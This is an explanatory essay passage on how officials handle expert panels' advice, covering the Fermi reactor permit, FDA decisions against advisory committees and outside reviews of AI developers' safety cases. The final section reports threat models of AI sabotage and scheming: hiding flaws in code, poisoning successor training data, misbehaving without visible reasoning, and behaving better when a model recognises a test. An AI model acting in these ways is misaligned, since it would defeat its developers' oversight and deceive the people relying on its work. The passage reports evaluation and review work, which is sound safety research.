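The AEC confirmed PRDC's permit in December 1958 and again in May 1959. The unions went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled two to one in June 1960 that the permit was illegal. The majority held that the AEC had to be as sure of a reactor's safety before construction as before operation.

On 12 June 1961 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote that Congress had intended a step-by-step process. At the first step, the AEC needed reasonable assurance that a reactor of the general type could run safely at the site. It could leave the definitive safety finding until the company applied to operate, because designs were changing quickly and engineers might solve problems during construction. The company was building at its own risk, and the AEC could not consider the company's investment when deciding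 whether to let it operate.

Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, doubted that the AEC could ignore the money already spent on a plant. After a company had spent millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency would want to be responsible for a useless plant.

The majority described what the law required, and Douglas predicted how officials would behave, so both could be right. The Court left it to the AEC to decide whether the reactor was safe.

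### The fuel melt of 1966

The evidence had improved by the time the AEC had to decide on operation. Researchers had run EBR-I with two new cores, and Britain and the Soviet Union had operated fast reactors. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote in its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) that the new data had removed its earlier reservations. It supported operation at up to one megawatt of heat, and in November 1964 it approved the full 200 megawatts.

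On 5 October 1966, while operators were raising the power, fuel in two of the reactor's assemblies partly melted. A piece of zirconium had come loose beneath the core and blocked the flow of sodium to them. It came from a lining that the designers had added as a safety measure, to protect the steel below from molten fuel. The operators shut the reactor down, and nobody was hurt.

PRDC spent three years preparing to restart. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) describes the changes, which included guards at the inlets of the fuel assemblies in the high-pressure part of the core to make it harder for a loose object to cut off the coolant. The committee supported a return to full power for a demonstration expected to take about six months, but said that longer operation as a test reactor might need a wider review. The reactor ran again in 1970 and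 shut down for good in 1972. The company decided that November to decommission it.

### What the accident proves about the letter

In 1956 the committee feared that the reactor might become unstable as it heated up, as EBR-I had, but the 1966 accident had a different cause, blocked coolant. The committee also feared that melted fuel might collect and set off a second, more violent reaction. Some fuel melted in 1966, but it didn't collect that way. The accident was too small to show whether the building would have contained a much worse one.

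Brooks's warning about surprises fits the accident far better. A loose piece of lining is the kind of trivial detail he had in mind, and no experiment on temperature coefficients would have revealed it. A prototype might not have revealed it either, unless its builders had fitted the same lining in the same way. His argument supports testing new designs far from cities more than it supports any particular prediction about this reactor.

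The accident also happened after the committee had withdrawn its objections. If the fuel melt proves that the AEC was wrong to trust the company in 1956, it also counts against the committee's approval in 1964. It is better to judge the 1956 decision by what people knew at the time. The AEC's staff agreed with the committee that the evidence was missing, but correctly expected research to supply most of it before the reactor ran. On the narrow question of whether the known problems could be solved, the commissioners took a risk and turned out to be right.

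The commissioners' handling of the letter is much harder to defend. They could have published it, explained why they expected the research to succeed and granted the same permit. Mazuzan and Walker conclude that the AEC's conduct contributed heavily to doubts about its credibility as a regulator. An official who overrules a panel may turn out to be right, but outsiders can judge that only if they can read the panel's advice and the official's reply.

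### The committee under the 2025 order

The committee's work is now shrinking. On 23 May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling the NRC to cut the committee's personnel and functions to the legal minimum. Its licensing reviews were to focus on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". According to the order, the NRC had guarded against remote risks without enough regard for the downsides of its caution, and only two of the reactors it had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. Trump wanted to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050.

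Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the order as a whole would weaken independent oversight of the industry. On the ACRS's role, the Fermi case gives some support to both sides. The committee's 1956 letter concerned an untried design, the kind of work the order directs it to concentrate on, and a committee with less routine work might do that job better. But not all dangers come from new designs. The doubts about emergency cooling that the AEC faced a decade later concerned ordinary water-cooled plants, and the Fermi fuel melted in a reactor that the committee had already cleared.

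The NRC took almost 18 months to write the order into its regulations. The resulting rule would end the committee's automatic review of licence renewals. As of 5 December 2026 it is not yet in force, and significant adverse comments could still keep it from taking effect in February 2027.

The President can't repeal the 1957 law by executive order, so the committee must still review applications to build and operate power reactors, and the public must still be able to read its reports. A company proposing another reactor like Fermi would face the same review. But if a reactor was damaged after it had its licence, as Fermi's was by 1969, the committee would probably review it only if the Commission chose to refer it.

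## How often has the FDA gone against its panels, and what followed?

The FDA's panels have voted on hundreds of products, and researchers have compared those votes with the agency's later decisions. These comparisons can show how often officials go against expert advice, which a single decision like the Fermi permit can't.

### Counting the disagreements

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) examined 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which a panel voted on a medical product. The FDA went against the panel's recommendation in 22% of cases, and was stricter than the panel in three quarters of those. Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, gives the totals as 62 stricter decisions and 21 more lenient ones.

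These figures make the FDA look much more cautious than its advisers partly because panels make far more favourable recommendations than unfavourable ones, which gives the agency more chances to be stricter. According to MedCity News (2019), the FDA was stricter after 23% of favourable recommendations and more lenient after 19% of unfavourable ones, so it departed from both at similar rates. Those percentages imply roughly 270 favourable recommendations and 110 unfavourable ones.

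Many of the 62 stricter decisions were delays. Forty-eight concerned new products, 29 of which later won approval. In 12 of the 21 lenient decisions, a panel had recommended a safety measure, such as a new warning, and the FDA had not taken it within a year. The FDA approved a new product, or a new use for an old one, against the panel's advice after only nine of the 376 meetings.

The FDA was more likely to go against a panel when the vote was close. Zhang and her colleagues measured agreement within a panel as the share of members who voted with the majority, and the link was statistically significant (p < 0.001, according to BioWorld (2019)). Members' conflicts of interest, press coverage and speeches by the public did not predict whether the FDA would disagree with a panel, though few members had declared conflicts by then.

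A close vote is weak advice. In the earlier example, each of the panel's 13 members has an independent 70% chance of being right. Each yes cancels out a no, so a 7 to 6 result carries no more information than one member's opinion, and the majority is right 70% of the time. A 10 to 3 result leaves a margin of seven votes, so the odds that the majority is right are (0.7 / 0.3)⁷, or about 377 to 1. Real members' errors aren't independent, so the real odds are much lower. But an official who departs from a 7 to 6 vote is still rejecting much weaker evidence than one who departs from a 10 to 3 vote.

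Unlike its panels, the FDA can also ask the company for more information or another trial, and wait. In early 2019 a panel split 8 to 8 on Zynquista, a diabetes drug that raised the risk of a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and the FDA turned it down a few months later.

Later counts found more agreement, partly because the researchers counted differently. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. 3D Communications, a firm that prepares companies for panel meetings, counted decisions from 2017 to 2022. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports that in those six years the FDA approved six products after a negative vote and refused 12 after a positive one.

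| Count | Votes covered | When the researchers judged the FDA's response | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 376, on drugs and devices, 2008–2015 | Within a year of the vote | 78% |
| Daval and colleagues | 298, on prescription drugs, 2010–2021 | November 2022 | 88% |
| 3D Communications, in Pink Sheet | 133, on drugs, biological products and devices, 2017–2022 | At the first decision after the meeting | 86% |

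The date at which approvals are counted matters most for drugs that a panel opposed. In the study by Daval and colleagues, 66 new drugs received a no vote, and the FDA had approved only 8 of them a year after the vote. By November 2022 it had approved 20 of 60, not counting drugs that a panel had voted on again. Among the approved drugs, the median time from vote to approval was 700 days after a no and 74 days after a yes. Many companies probably came back with better evidence, so most of these later approvals were not overrulings in the way the Fermi permit was.

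However, the FDA seldom showed the new evidence to the panel. It asked a panel to vote a second time on only eight drugs. Six had lost the first vote, but all eight won the second and went on sale.

High agreement between the FDA and its panels doesn't prove that the panels change the agency's decisions. Daval and colleagues point out that advisers may predict what the FDA was going to do anyway, or that the FDA may organise a meeting to favour the answer it wants.

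In 2025, the FDA went against its advisers in three of the seven decisions Jefferies counted, up from 16% of decisions between 2020 and 2024, BioSpace reported. The agency approved the cancer drugs Zusduri and Blenrep after negative votes and refused SI-6603, an injection for back pain, after a positive one. The rise may be chance, because three or more decisions against the advisers out of seven would happen about 9% of the time if the underlying rate were still 16%.

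### Eteplirsen, 2016

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease, found mostly in boys, that destroys the muscles because the body makes almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres. Sarepta Therapeutics designed eteplirsen (sold as Exondys 51) to help patients with certain mutations make a shortened version of the protein. In April 2016 the company presented its small trial of the drug to the FDA's committee on nervous system drugs.

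The committee voted on two kinds of approval. Full approval requires substantial evidence that a drug helps patients. Accelerated approval requires only an effect on a marker, such as the level of a protein, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and the company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. The members voted 7 to 3 against full approval, with three abstentions, and 8 to 5 against accelerated approval. One member then said he had meant to vote for it, so the intended result was 7 to 6 against.

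Eric Bastings, a senior FDA reviewer, praised the patients' campaign for the drug but told the meeting that the data must be "sufficient to draw valid scientific conclusions". His colleague Robert Temple said the FDA sometimes accepts comparisons with past patients when a disease is rare and fatal. RAPS (2016) noted that it was unclear whether Sarepta would ever run a randomised trial if it won accelerated approval.

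The FDA then asked for more evidence and said it would approve the drug within four business days if new tests showed a meaningful rise in dystrophin, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys 51 Clinical Development Timeline* (2016). Sarepta sent the results on 27 June. On 14 July Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, signed a memo granting accelerated approval. Two days later Ellis Unger, who ran one of the offices under her, signed a memo recommending rejection.

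Unger and Woodcock disagreed about how much dystrophin was enough. Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval* reports that Unger thought a patient needed at least 10% of the normal level for the disease to change course. Woodcock rejected any such threshold and said the tests clearly showed an increase in some patients. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval After Eteplirsen* reports that she argued flexibility was justified because the disease kills children, no treatment existed, the drug would suit only a small part of an already small group of patients, and it had been relatively safe. She also blamed the FDA's new-drugs office for never saying what size of effect would count.

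On 18 July Unger filed a formal appeal, the 27-page *Agency Scientific Dispute* (Unger, 2016). According to RAPS, he reported that the neurology reviewers, the statisticians, the clinical pharmacologists, his own office and the head of the new-drugs office all thought the company had not shown that the drug worked at the dose it had tested. He also complained about how Woodcock had reached her decision. BioPharma Dive reported that she had held between six and 12 meetings with patient groups very early in the review, and that some senior staff thought her involvement had a "chilling" effect on scientific debate.

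The appeal went to a review board under Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, who reported on it to the commissioner, Robert Califf, in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016). On 16 September Califf let Woodcock's decision stand. He found adequate evidence for it in the record and said he had no more technical expertise than the people already involved. According to CQ Roll Call, he also thought it would be wrong for a political appointee to change the decision.

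A good argument for Califf's restraint is that a commissioner who overturns career scientists in one case makes it easier for a later commissioner to do so for political reasons. But his restraint also meant that the appeal never produced an independent judgement of whether the drug worked. The reviewers and a narrow majority of the panel said the evidence fell short, one official disagreed, and Califf deferred to that official.

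The FDA approved eteplirsen on 19 September 2016. Woodcock said the agency looked forward to a confirmatory trial that Sarepta "must conduct after approval", according to Fortune (2016). Sarepta did not run the trial on time. Unger had warned Califf that the case would set a precedent for approving drugs on the opinion of the centre's director. Sarepta later sought approval for a similar drug, golodirsen, based on the same marker. Unger objected again, this time also because of infections and possible kidney damage. Peter Stein, another senior official, approved golodirsen on appeal but criticised Sarepta for the missing eteplirsen trial, according to Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*.

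### Aducanumab, 2021

In November 2020, four years after the eteplirsen vote, the same committee reviewed aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, later sold as Aduhelm. One of Biogen's two large trials appeared to show that a high dose slowed mental decline, and the other did not. The FDA asked the members whether they could treat the favourable trial as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

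In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, through accelerated approval. The drug clears amyloid plaques, clumps of protein in the brain that are typical of Alzheimer's disease, and the agency judged that clearing them was reasonably likely to help patients. FDA officials had told the committee that accelerated approval was not under consideration, so the members had voted on whether the drug slowed decline, not on whether plaque was a good enough marker. According to Pink Sheet, officials later told congressional investigators that they had used data from several drug development programmes, and that these data weren't available when the committee met.

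Three members of the committee resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, co-wrote the 2010 to 2021 count by Daval and colleagues, so he had a personal reason to study how the FDA treats its advisers. His involvement doesn't make the count wrong, since it relies on public minutes and approval records, and its main result is that the FDA usually follows its panels.

Woodcock, by then acting commissioner, asked the health department's inspector general to examine contacts between FDA staff and Biogen. Two committees of the House of Representatives also investigated. They criticised the approval process and proposed, among other changes, guidelines for briefing packages that the FDA and a company write together for a panel. Panel members reading a joint package can't easily see where the agency's own scientists disagree with the company.

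Biogen gained less from the approval than it had hoped. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided in 2022 to cover the drug only for patients in clinical trials. Joseph Ross, who worked on the 2008 to 2015 count, had anticipated the problem in 2019, when he told MedCity News that if the evidence isn't strong enough for the committee, "you have to wonder if it's strong enough for the payers." In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial.

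That trial can no longer show whether aducanumab worked. The FDA's reasoning about plaque had some basis, since a large trial of lecanemab, a similar drug, later found that it modestly slowed decline. The committee might have accepted this reasoning if the FDA had presented it to them.

### What a good overruling looks like

These cases suggest some standards for rejecting a panel's advice well, whether or not the decision turns out to be right.

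Giving written reasons is the easiest standard to meet. In the eteplirsen case, the FDA released memos from both sides, so anyone can read why Unger wanted 10% dystrophin and Woodcock did not. In 1956, by contrast, the AEC withheld its reactor committee's letter from Congress when it allowed construction of the Fermi plant. Published reasons let other experts find the weak step in an argument and let people hold later officials to what earlier ones said. They are most useful when they answer the panel's objections one by one.

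The official should also decide the same question that the panel answered. Woodcock did, since the committee had voted on accelerated approval, although she had test results that the members had never seen. In the aducanumab case, both the question and the evidence changed. The FDA could have reconvened the committee or asked the members for written opinions on the new basis for approval. Either would have taken time, which matters to people with a disease that gets worse every month, but seven months passed between the vote and the approval. The eight repeat votes show that panels can change their minds.

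In 2019 a cancer panel voted 8 to 5 to delay a decision on selinexor (Xpovio), a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, until a larger trial had finished. The FDA approved it a few months later, partly because of early results from that trial, which the trial's safety monitors had supplied in confidence. Publishing unfinished results can ruin a trial, because patients and doctors may drop out of the arm that seems to be doing worse. The law lets the agency close a meeting in exceptional circumstances, and it closed two of the 409 meetings that Daval and colleagues studied. A closed session would have let the panel judge the selinexor results without making them public.

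Finally, an official who approves a product on thin evidence should require more evidence, with a deadline and a penalty for missing it. Accelerated approval already requires a confirmatory trial, but the one for eteplirsen still ran late. Once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to hurry, and patients have less reason to join a trial where they might get a placebo. The surest way to avoid this problem is to wait for the trial results before approving the drug. The FDA did so with the cancer drug pembrolizumab for one type of breast cancer, after a panel voted to defer the decision, though it did not ask the panel about the results.

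### Deciding not to ask

The FDA's drug committees met 50 times in 2012 but 18 times in each of 2020 and 2021, according to Daval and colleagues. Meetings on new drugs fell from 26 to 8 over the same years. More than half of the new drugs the FDA approved in 2010 had gone to a panel, compared with 6% in 2021.

The pandemic explains little of this, because the FDA could easily meet online. Daval and colleagues suggest that the agency may have become choosier or relied more on its own reviewers and industry experts.

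Meetings became even rarer under the second Trump administration. Genevieve Kanter found that the FDA held 38 meetings across all its committees in 2024 and 14 in 2025, and that drug meetings fell by 72% (reported in Lawrence 2026, *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*). After July 2025, no panel considered a drug application until 30 April 2026 (BioSpace, *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*).

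In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency "would like to get away" from panels on individual drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*, he said the meetings were a great deal of work for companies and the FDA, and were mainly useful for showing the public how the agency thinks. He said they had become redundant because the FDA had begun publishing its drug rejection letters. He would still convene committees on general questions, such as which outcomes to measure in Duchenne trials. He appeared to soften these remarks in a later interview, and he left the agency in November.

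In March 2026, a senior FDA official speaking anonymously at a press conference about a treatment for Huntington's disease called the agency's advisory committees costly and slow. The official added that members "do not do their homework" and that some might have conflicts of interest.

The complaint about the cost of panel meetings is fair. Sydnexis, a company with eye drops for short-sighted children, said it spent millions of dollars preparing for a meeting in 2025 before the FDA told it that none was needed. Some staff also thought the agency had held meetings for political cover rather than scientific advice. Richard Pazdur, who briefly ran the drug centre after Tidmarsh, wanted shorter briefing documents, which would reduce the cost while keeping the meetings.

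Tidmarsh's argument about rejection letters is much weaker. Peter Lurie, who led the 2006 study of panel votes and later worked at the FDA, replied that a letter explains a decision after the agency has made it, while a meeting lets outsiders comment beforehand. The letters also cover only rejections, so there would have been none for aducanumab, which the FDA approved. Califf said it was "extremely useful" for FDA staff to hear other experts before deciding, and the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch said panel members might ask questions that neither the company nor the agency had considered.

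His idea of general committees has more merit than his critics allowed, as the Duchenne example shows. If a panel had settled before 2016 how much dystrophin was likely to help patients, Woodcock and Unger would have had far less to argue about. But a general panel can only set the standard, and someone still has to judge whether a particular trial met it. With aducanumab, that judgement was the difficult part, because the two trials pointed in different directions.

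Kanter suggested that another motive for holding fewer meetings was to concentrate power in agencies that would no longer have to answer to outside experts. Nothing in the record proves this. But Marty Makary, the commissioner in 2025, objected in 2022 when the FDA approved COVID boosters for teenagers without consulting its vaccine committee. He was outside the agency then, and he called the decision "a slap in the face to science".

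The FDA also replaced some committee meetings with its new "expert panels". In July 2025 one panel considered the boxed warning on hormone therapy for menopause. The speakers presented their views in turn, and the agency did not ask them to deliberate or make a joint recommendation. Makary later said the removal of the warning was "based on" this panel. *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (Craven, 2026) summarises an article in which Daval and Kesselheim argue that the FDA was seeking advice after making up its mind. They add that the law requires drug committees to meet "regularly and at appropriate intervals", so the agency can't stop convening them. Kanter doubted that anyone had enough to gain from suing, and thought a successful lawsuit would improve the procedure without changing the policy.

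The policy changed after Makary resigned in May 2026. His temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, publicly favoured more meetings, and by July the FDA had scheduled several, including the peptide panel and a review of deramiocel, Capricor Therapeutics' cell therapy for heart damage in Duchenne patients.

The FDA handled deramiocel under both policies. A senior official scheduled a committee meeting on it for mid-2025, but Vinay Prasad, who headed the FDA's centre for biological products, cancelled the meeting, and the agency rejected the therapy that July. Capricor returned with a new trial, and a panel voted against the therapy on 29 July 2026 (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). In November the FDA rejected it again and accused the company of "serious data integrity violations" (Wu, 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*). Only the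 second rejection followed a public debate. A study that compares votes with outcomes would record that rejection as agreement, although the panel had voted on whether the therapy worked and the agency's stated reason was the reliability of the data.

More meetings help only if the members are knowledgeable and independent. BioSpace reported that the cell therapy committee had four standing members just before the July review, so the FDA had to fill the other seats with temporary ones. Three agency officials told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new committee members, which career staff used to do. Pazdur objected that nobody should choose advisers "on the basis of ideology". Diana Zuckerman, the health researcher who had criticised the 2013 report on conflicts, saw little point in meetings whose outcome officials had already decided.

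Diamantas resigned effective 4 December 2026, and the health department named Sara Brenner, a physician, as the next acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). The phrase "appropriate intervals" sets no minimum number of meetings, so Brenner can hold as many or as few as she likes unless a court rules otherwise.

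## Who reviews AI safety cases now, and how independent are they?

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires an outside panel to approve an advanced AI model before its developer releases it. American developers accept outside review voluntarily and largely choose their own reviewers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes a White House official who said that companies worried about their models have "every right, reason and ability" to slow them down. The European Commission can make a company restrict or withdraw a model, but it does not approve models in advance.

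Several outside groups review developers' safety arguments. The most active is Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models and assesses their risks. None of these groups can stop a release, and most of their reviews appeared after the model was in use.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports in which it argues from evidence that its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These reports serve much of the purpose of a safety case. In 2025 the company wrote one about *sabotage risk*, the danger that a model acting against its developer's wishes would contribute to a later disaster. It described nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding flaws in code or poisoning the data used to train its successors. It argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were too unreliable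 for long, complicated tasks, couldn't dependably hide their reasoning during such tasks and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

METR saw much more evidence than the public did. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by an Anthropic team, samples of test data and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 fell below a danger threshold. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic replied in writing and in interviews, but METR could not publish Anthropic's answers about the assumptions.

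Anthropic also asked METR to publicly assess the redactions. METR found that the company had cut a small amount of technical detail, had marked every cut and had acceptable reasons, namely preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets. METR asked for a summary of one set of redacted facts that mattered to its conclusions, and Anthropic added one.

METR agreed that the risk was very low. It disagreed mainly with Anthropic's claim about hidden reasoning. A model might act badly by something like instinct, without first planning in words, and people who monitor its written reasoning would see nothing wrong. METR thought this unlikely in Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

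METR and Anthropic exchanged drafts before publishing. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3. Much of that drop came from Anthropic fixing problems that METR had found, but someone who reads only the final documents can't tell how weak the first argument was. In 2026 METR began publishing separate reviews of the original report and the revised version, and it recommends that people read the first.

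In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It had read five passages that Anthropic kept from the public and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. This time it objected most to Anthropic's tests of whether the model behaved as intended. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and the tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR suspected that more had gone unnoticed. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

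A panel deciding before a release would not have that evidence and would have to rely on the company's tests, the part of the argument that METR trusted least.

METR's next review, in May 2026, was its harshest. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development, relying partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

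A panel that treated a system as unsafe until its safety case was convincing would have sent back Anthropic's February argument, even though the argument's conclusion was probably right. METR could only publish its objections to the argument.

### The warning threshold

Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026, covering the models it had in mid-July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

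In the public version of its report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". METR also read the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

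If a company waits for conclusive evidence that its models have crossed an early-warning threshold, it will find out too late for the warning to be useful. An estimate of 1.97 with a plausible range that extends above two is therefore a good reason to act as if the models had crossed it.

METR published a second, longer study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

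The main measure was a combined score on many benchmark tests. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading of that guess, if a company is moving at twice its old speed, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3, which would put AI's own contribution between about 1.2 and 2.6. METR therefore couldn't tell from the data whether AI alone had doubled the pace, and "plausible" was about the strongest word it could justify.

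Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that it had cut details that could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, because publishing a way to speed up AI research could spread the danger METR was assessing. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether they mattered to its conclusions, so readers could know that the public evidence was incomplete. But METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. In the 2025 review, by contrast, an outsider could follow most of the argument.

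The redactions also made it harder to weigh disagreement inside METR. Brinsa reports that most of the staff on the study thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, and Chan and Huamani mention some disagreement. A sceptical reader would want to know what the others thought and why, and might need the redacted figures to judge who was right.

Anthropic also controlled the questions. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this. The FDA similarly decides what to ask its panels, but a panel can at least vote on a question of its own.

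### A review without the developer's help

Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model received a very different kind of review. In the published case, DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that to do severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and enough *situational awareness*, or understanding of its own circumstances. It then argued that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

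*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six people from City St George's, University of London, and two AI governance groups. Each reviewer worked about one day a week for three months, or about four months of one person's time in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument and for sharing its tests.

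Many of the gaps the reviewers found in DeepMind's safety case concerned what it covered and what it was for. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They couldn't tell whether the case covered only the language model or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it. DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment", but this could mean one research team or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to release the model or had written it as a research exercise.

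The reviewers also disputed the first step of the argument. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need the same skill. The reviewers found no case studies or data supporting this and offered two counterexamples in which severe harm required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a bad software release.

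These examples weaken DeepMind's argument but don't refute it. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Both disasters were also accidents, and a model causing one deliberately would have to disguise its sabotage as an honest mistake. But that probably takes much less skill than DeepMind assumed, since ordinary controls failed to stop two honest mistakes.

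The reviewers worked mainly from what DeepMind had published, so the company could not withhold that evidence or cut it from their paper, but they also could not find out whether the missing definitions and risk analyses existed inside DeepMind. At Anthropic, METR could see much more but publish less of it.

### What the companies allow

The terms of these reviews changed quickly in 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar pledge. Both companies had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers promised to work with independent evaluators.

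| Review | What the reviewers could use | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | The model, for ten business days | Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final text |
| METR's review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review and did neither |
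| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose that it had |
| METR staff at Anthropic, announced in October 2026 | Internal tools, equipment and office space for six people | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November 2026 | Agreed areas of work, for six people over four months | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
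| Transluce at OpenAI, announced in November 2026 | OpenAI's internal alignment tests, over six weeks on site | As for Apollo Research |

The September test is the only one of these that METR presented as a check before release, but METR (2026) wrote that the test was not meant to verify whether Opus 5.5 complied with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. The October review came closer to checking a safety argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, however, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called it relatively lightweight and said they had worked under older terms than the ones Anthropic had just announced.

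Those new terms appear in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. It also set conditions that its evaluators should have relevant expertise and hold no shares in the company they evaluate. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's permission, which *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) treated as the most important part of the deal. Other evaluators, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, thought expertise and repeatable tests mattered as well as access.

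On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Its rules for these groups include disclosure of conflicts and a cool-off period, which normally means a reviewer must wait before taking a job with the company. The FDA imposes no such wait on its panel members.

Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the narrower job of checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.

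These arrangements fall short of what Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than "employee level" access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but welcomed the choice of evaluators. Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI described the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. A company can narrow a voluntary promise this way without breaking any rule or getting a regulator's approval.

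### Conflict rules for evaluators

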